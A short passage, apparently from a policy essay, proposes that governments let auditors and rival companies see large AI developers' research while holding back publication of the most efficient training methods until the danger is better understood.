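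Governments could begin by giving auditors and rival companies full access to research at the large developers, without publishing the most efficient training methods. That would preserve some of the oversight Cotra wants and keep the methods from small teams for a while. Outside scientists would see less, and some methods would still leak. But because a method can't be withdrawn after thousands of people have read it, governments could wait to publish until they know whether the danger is small.
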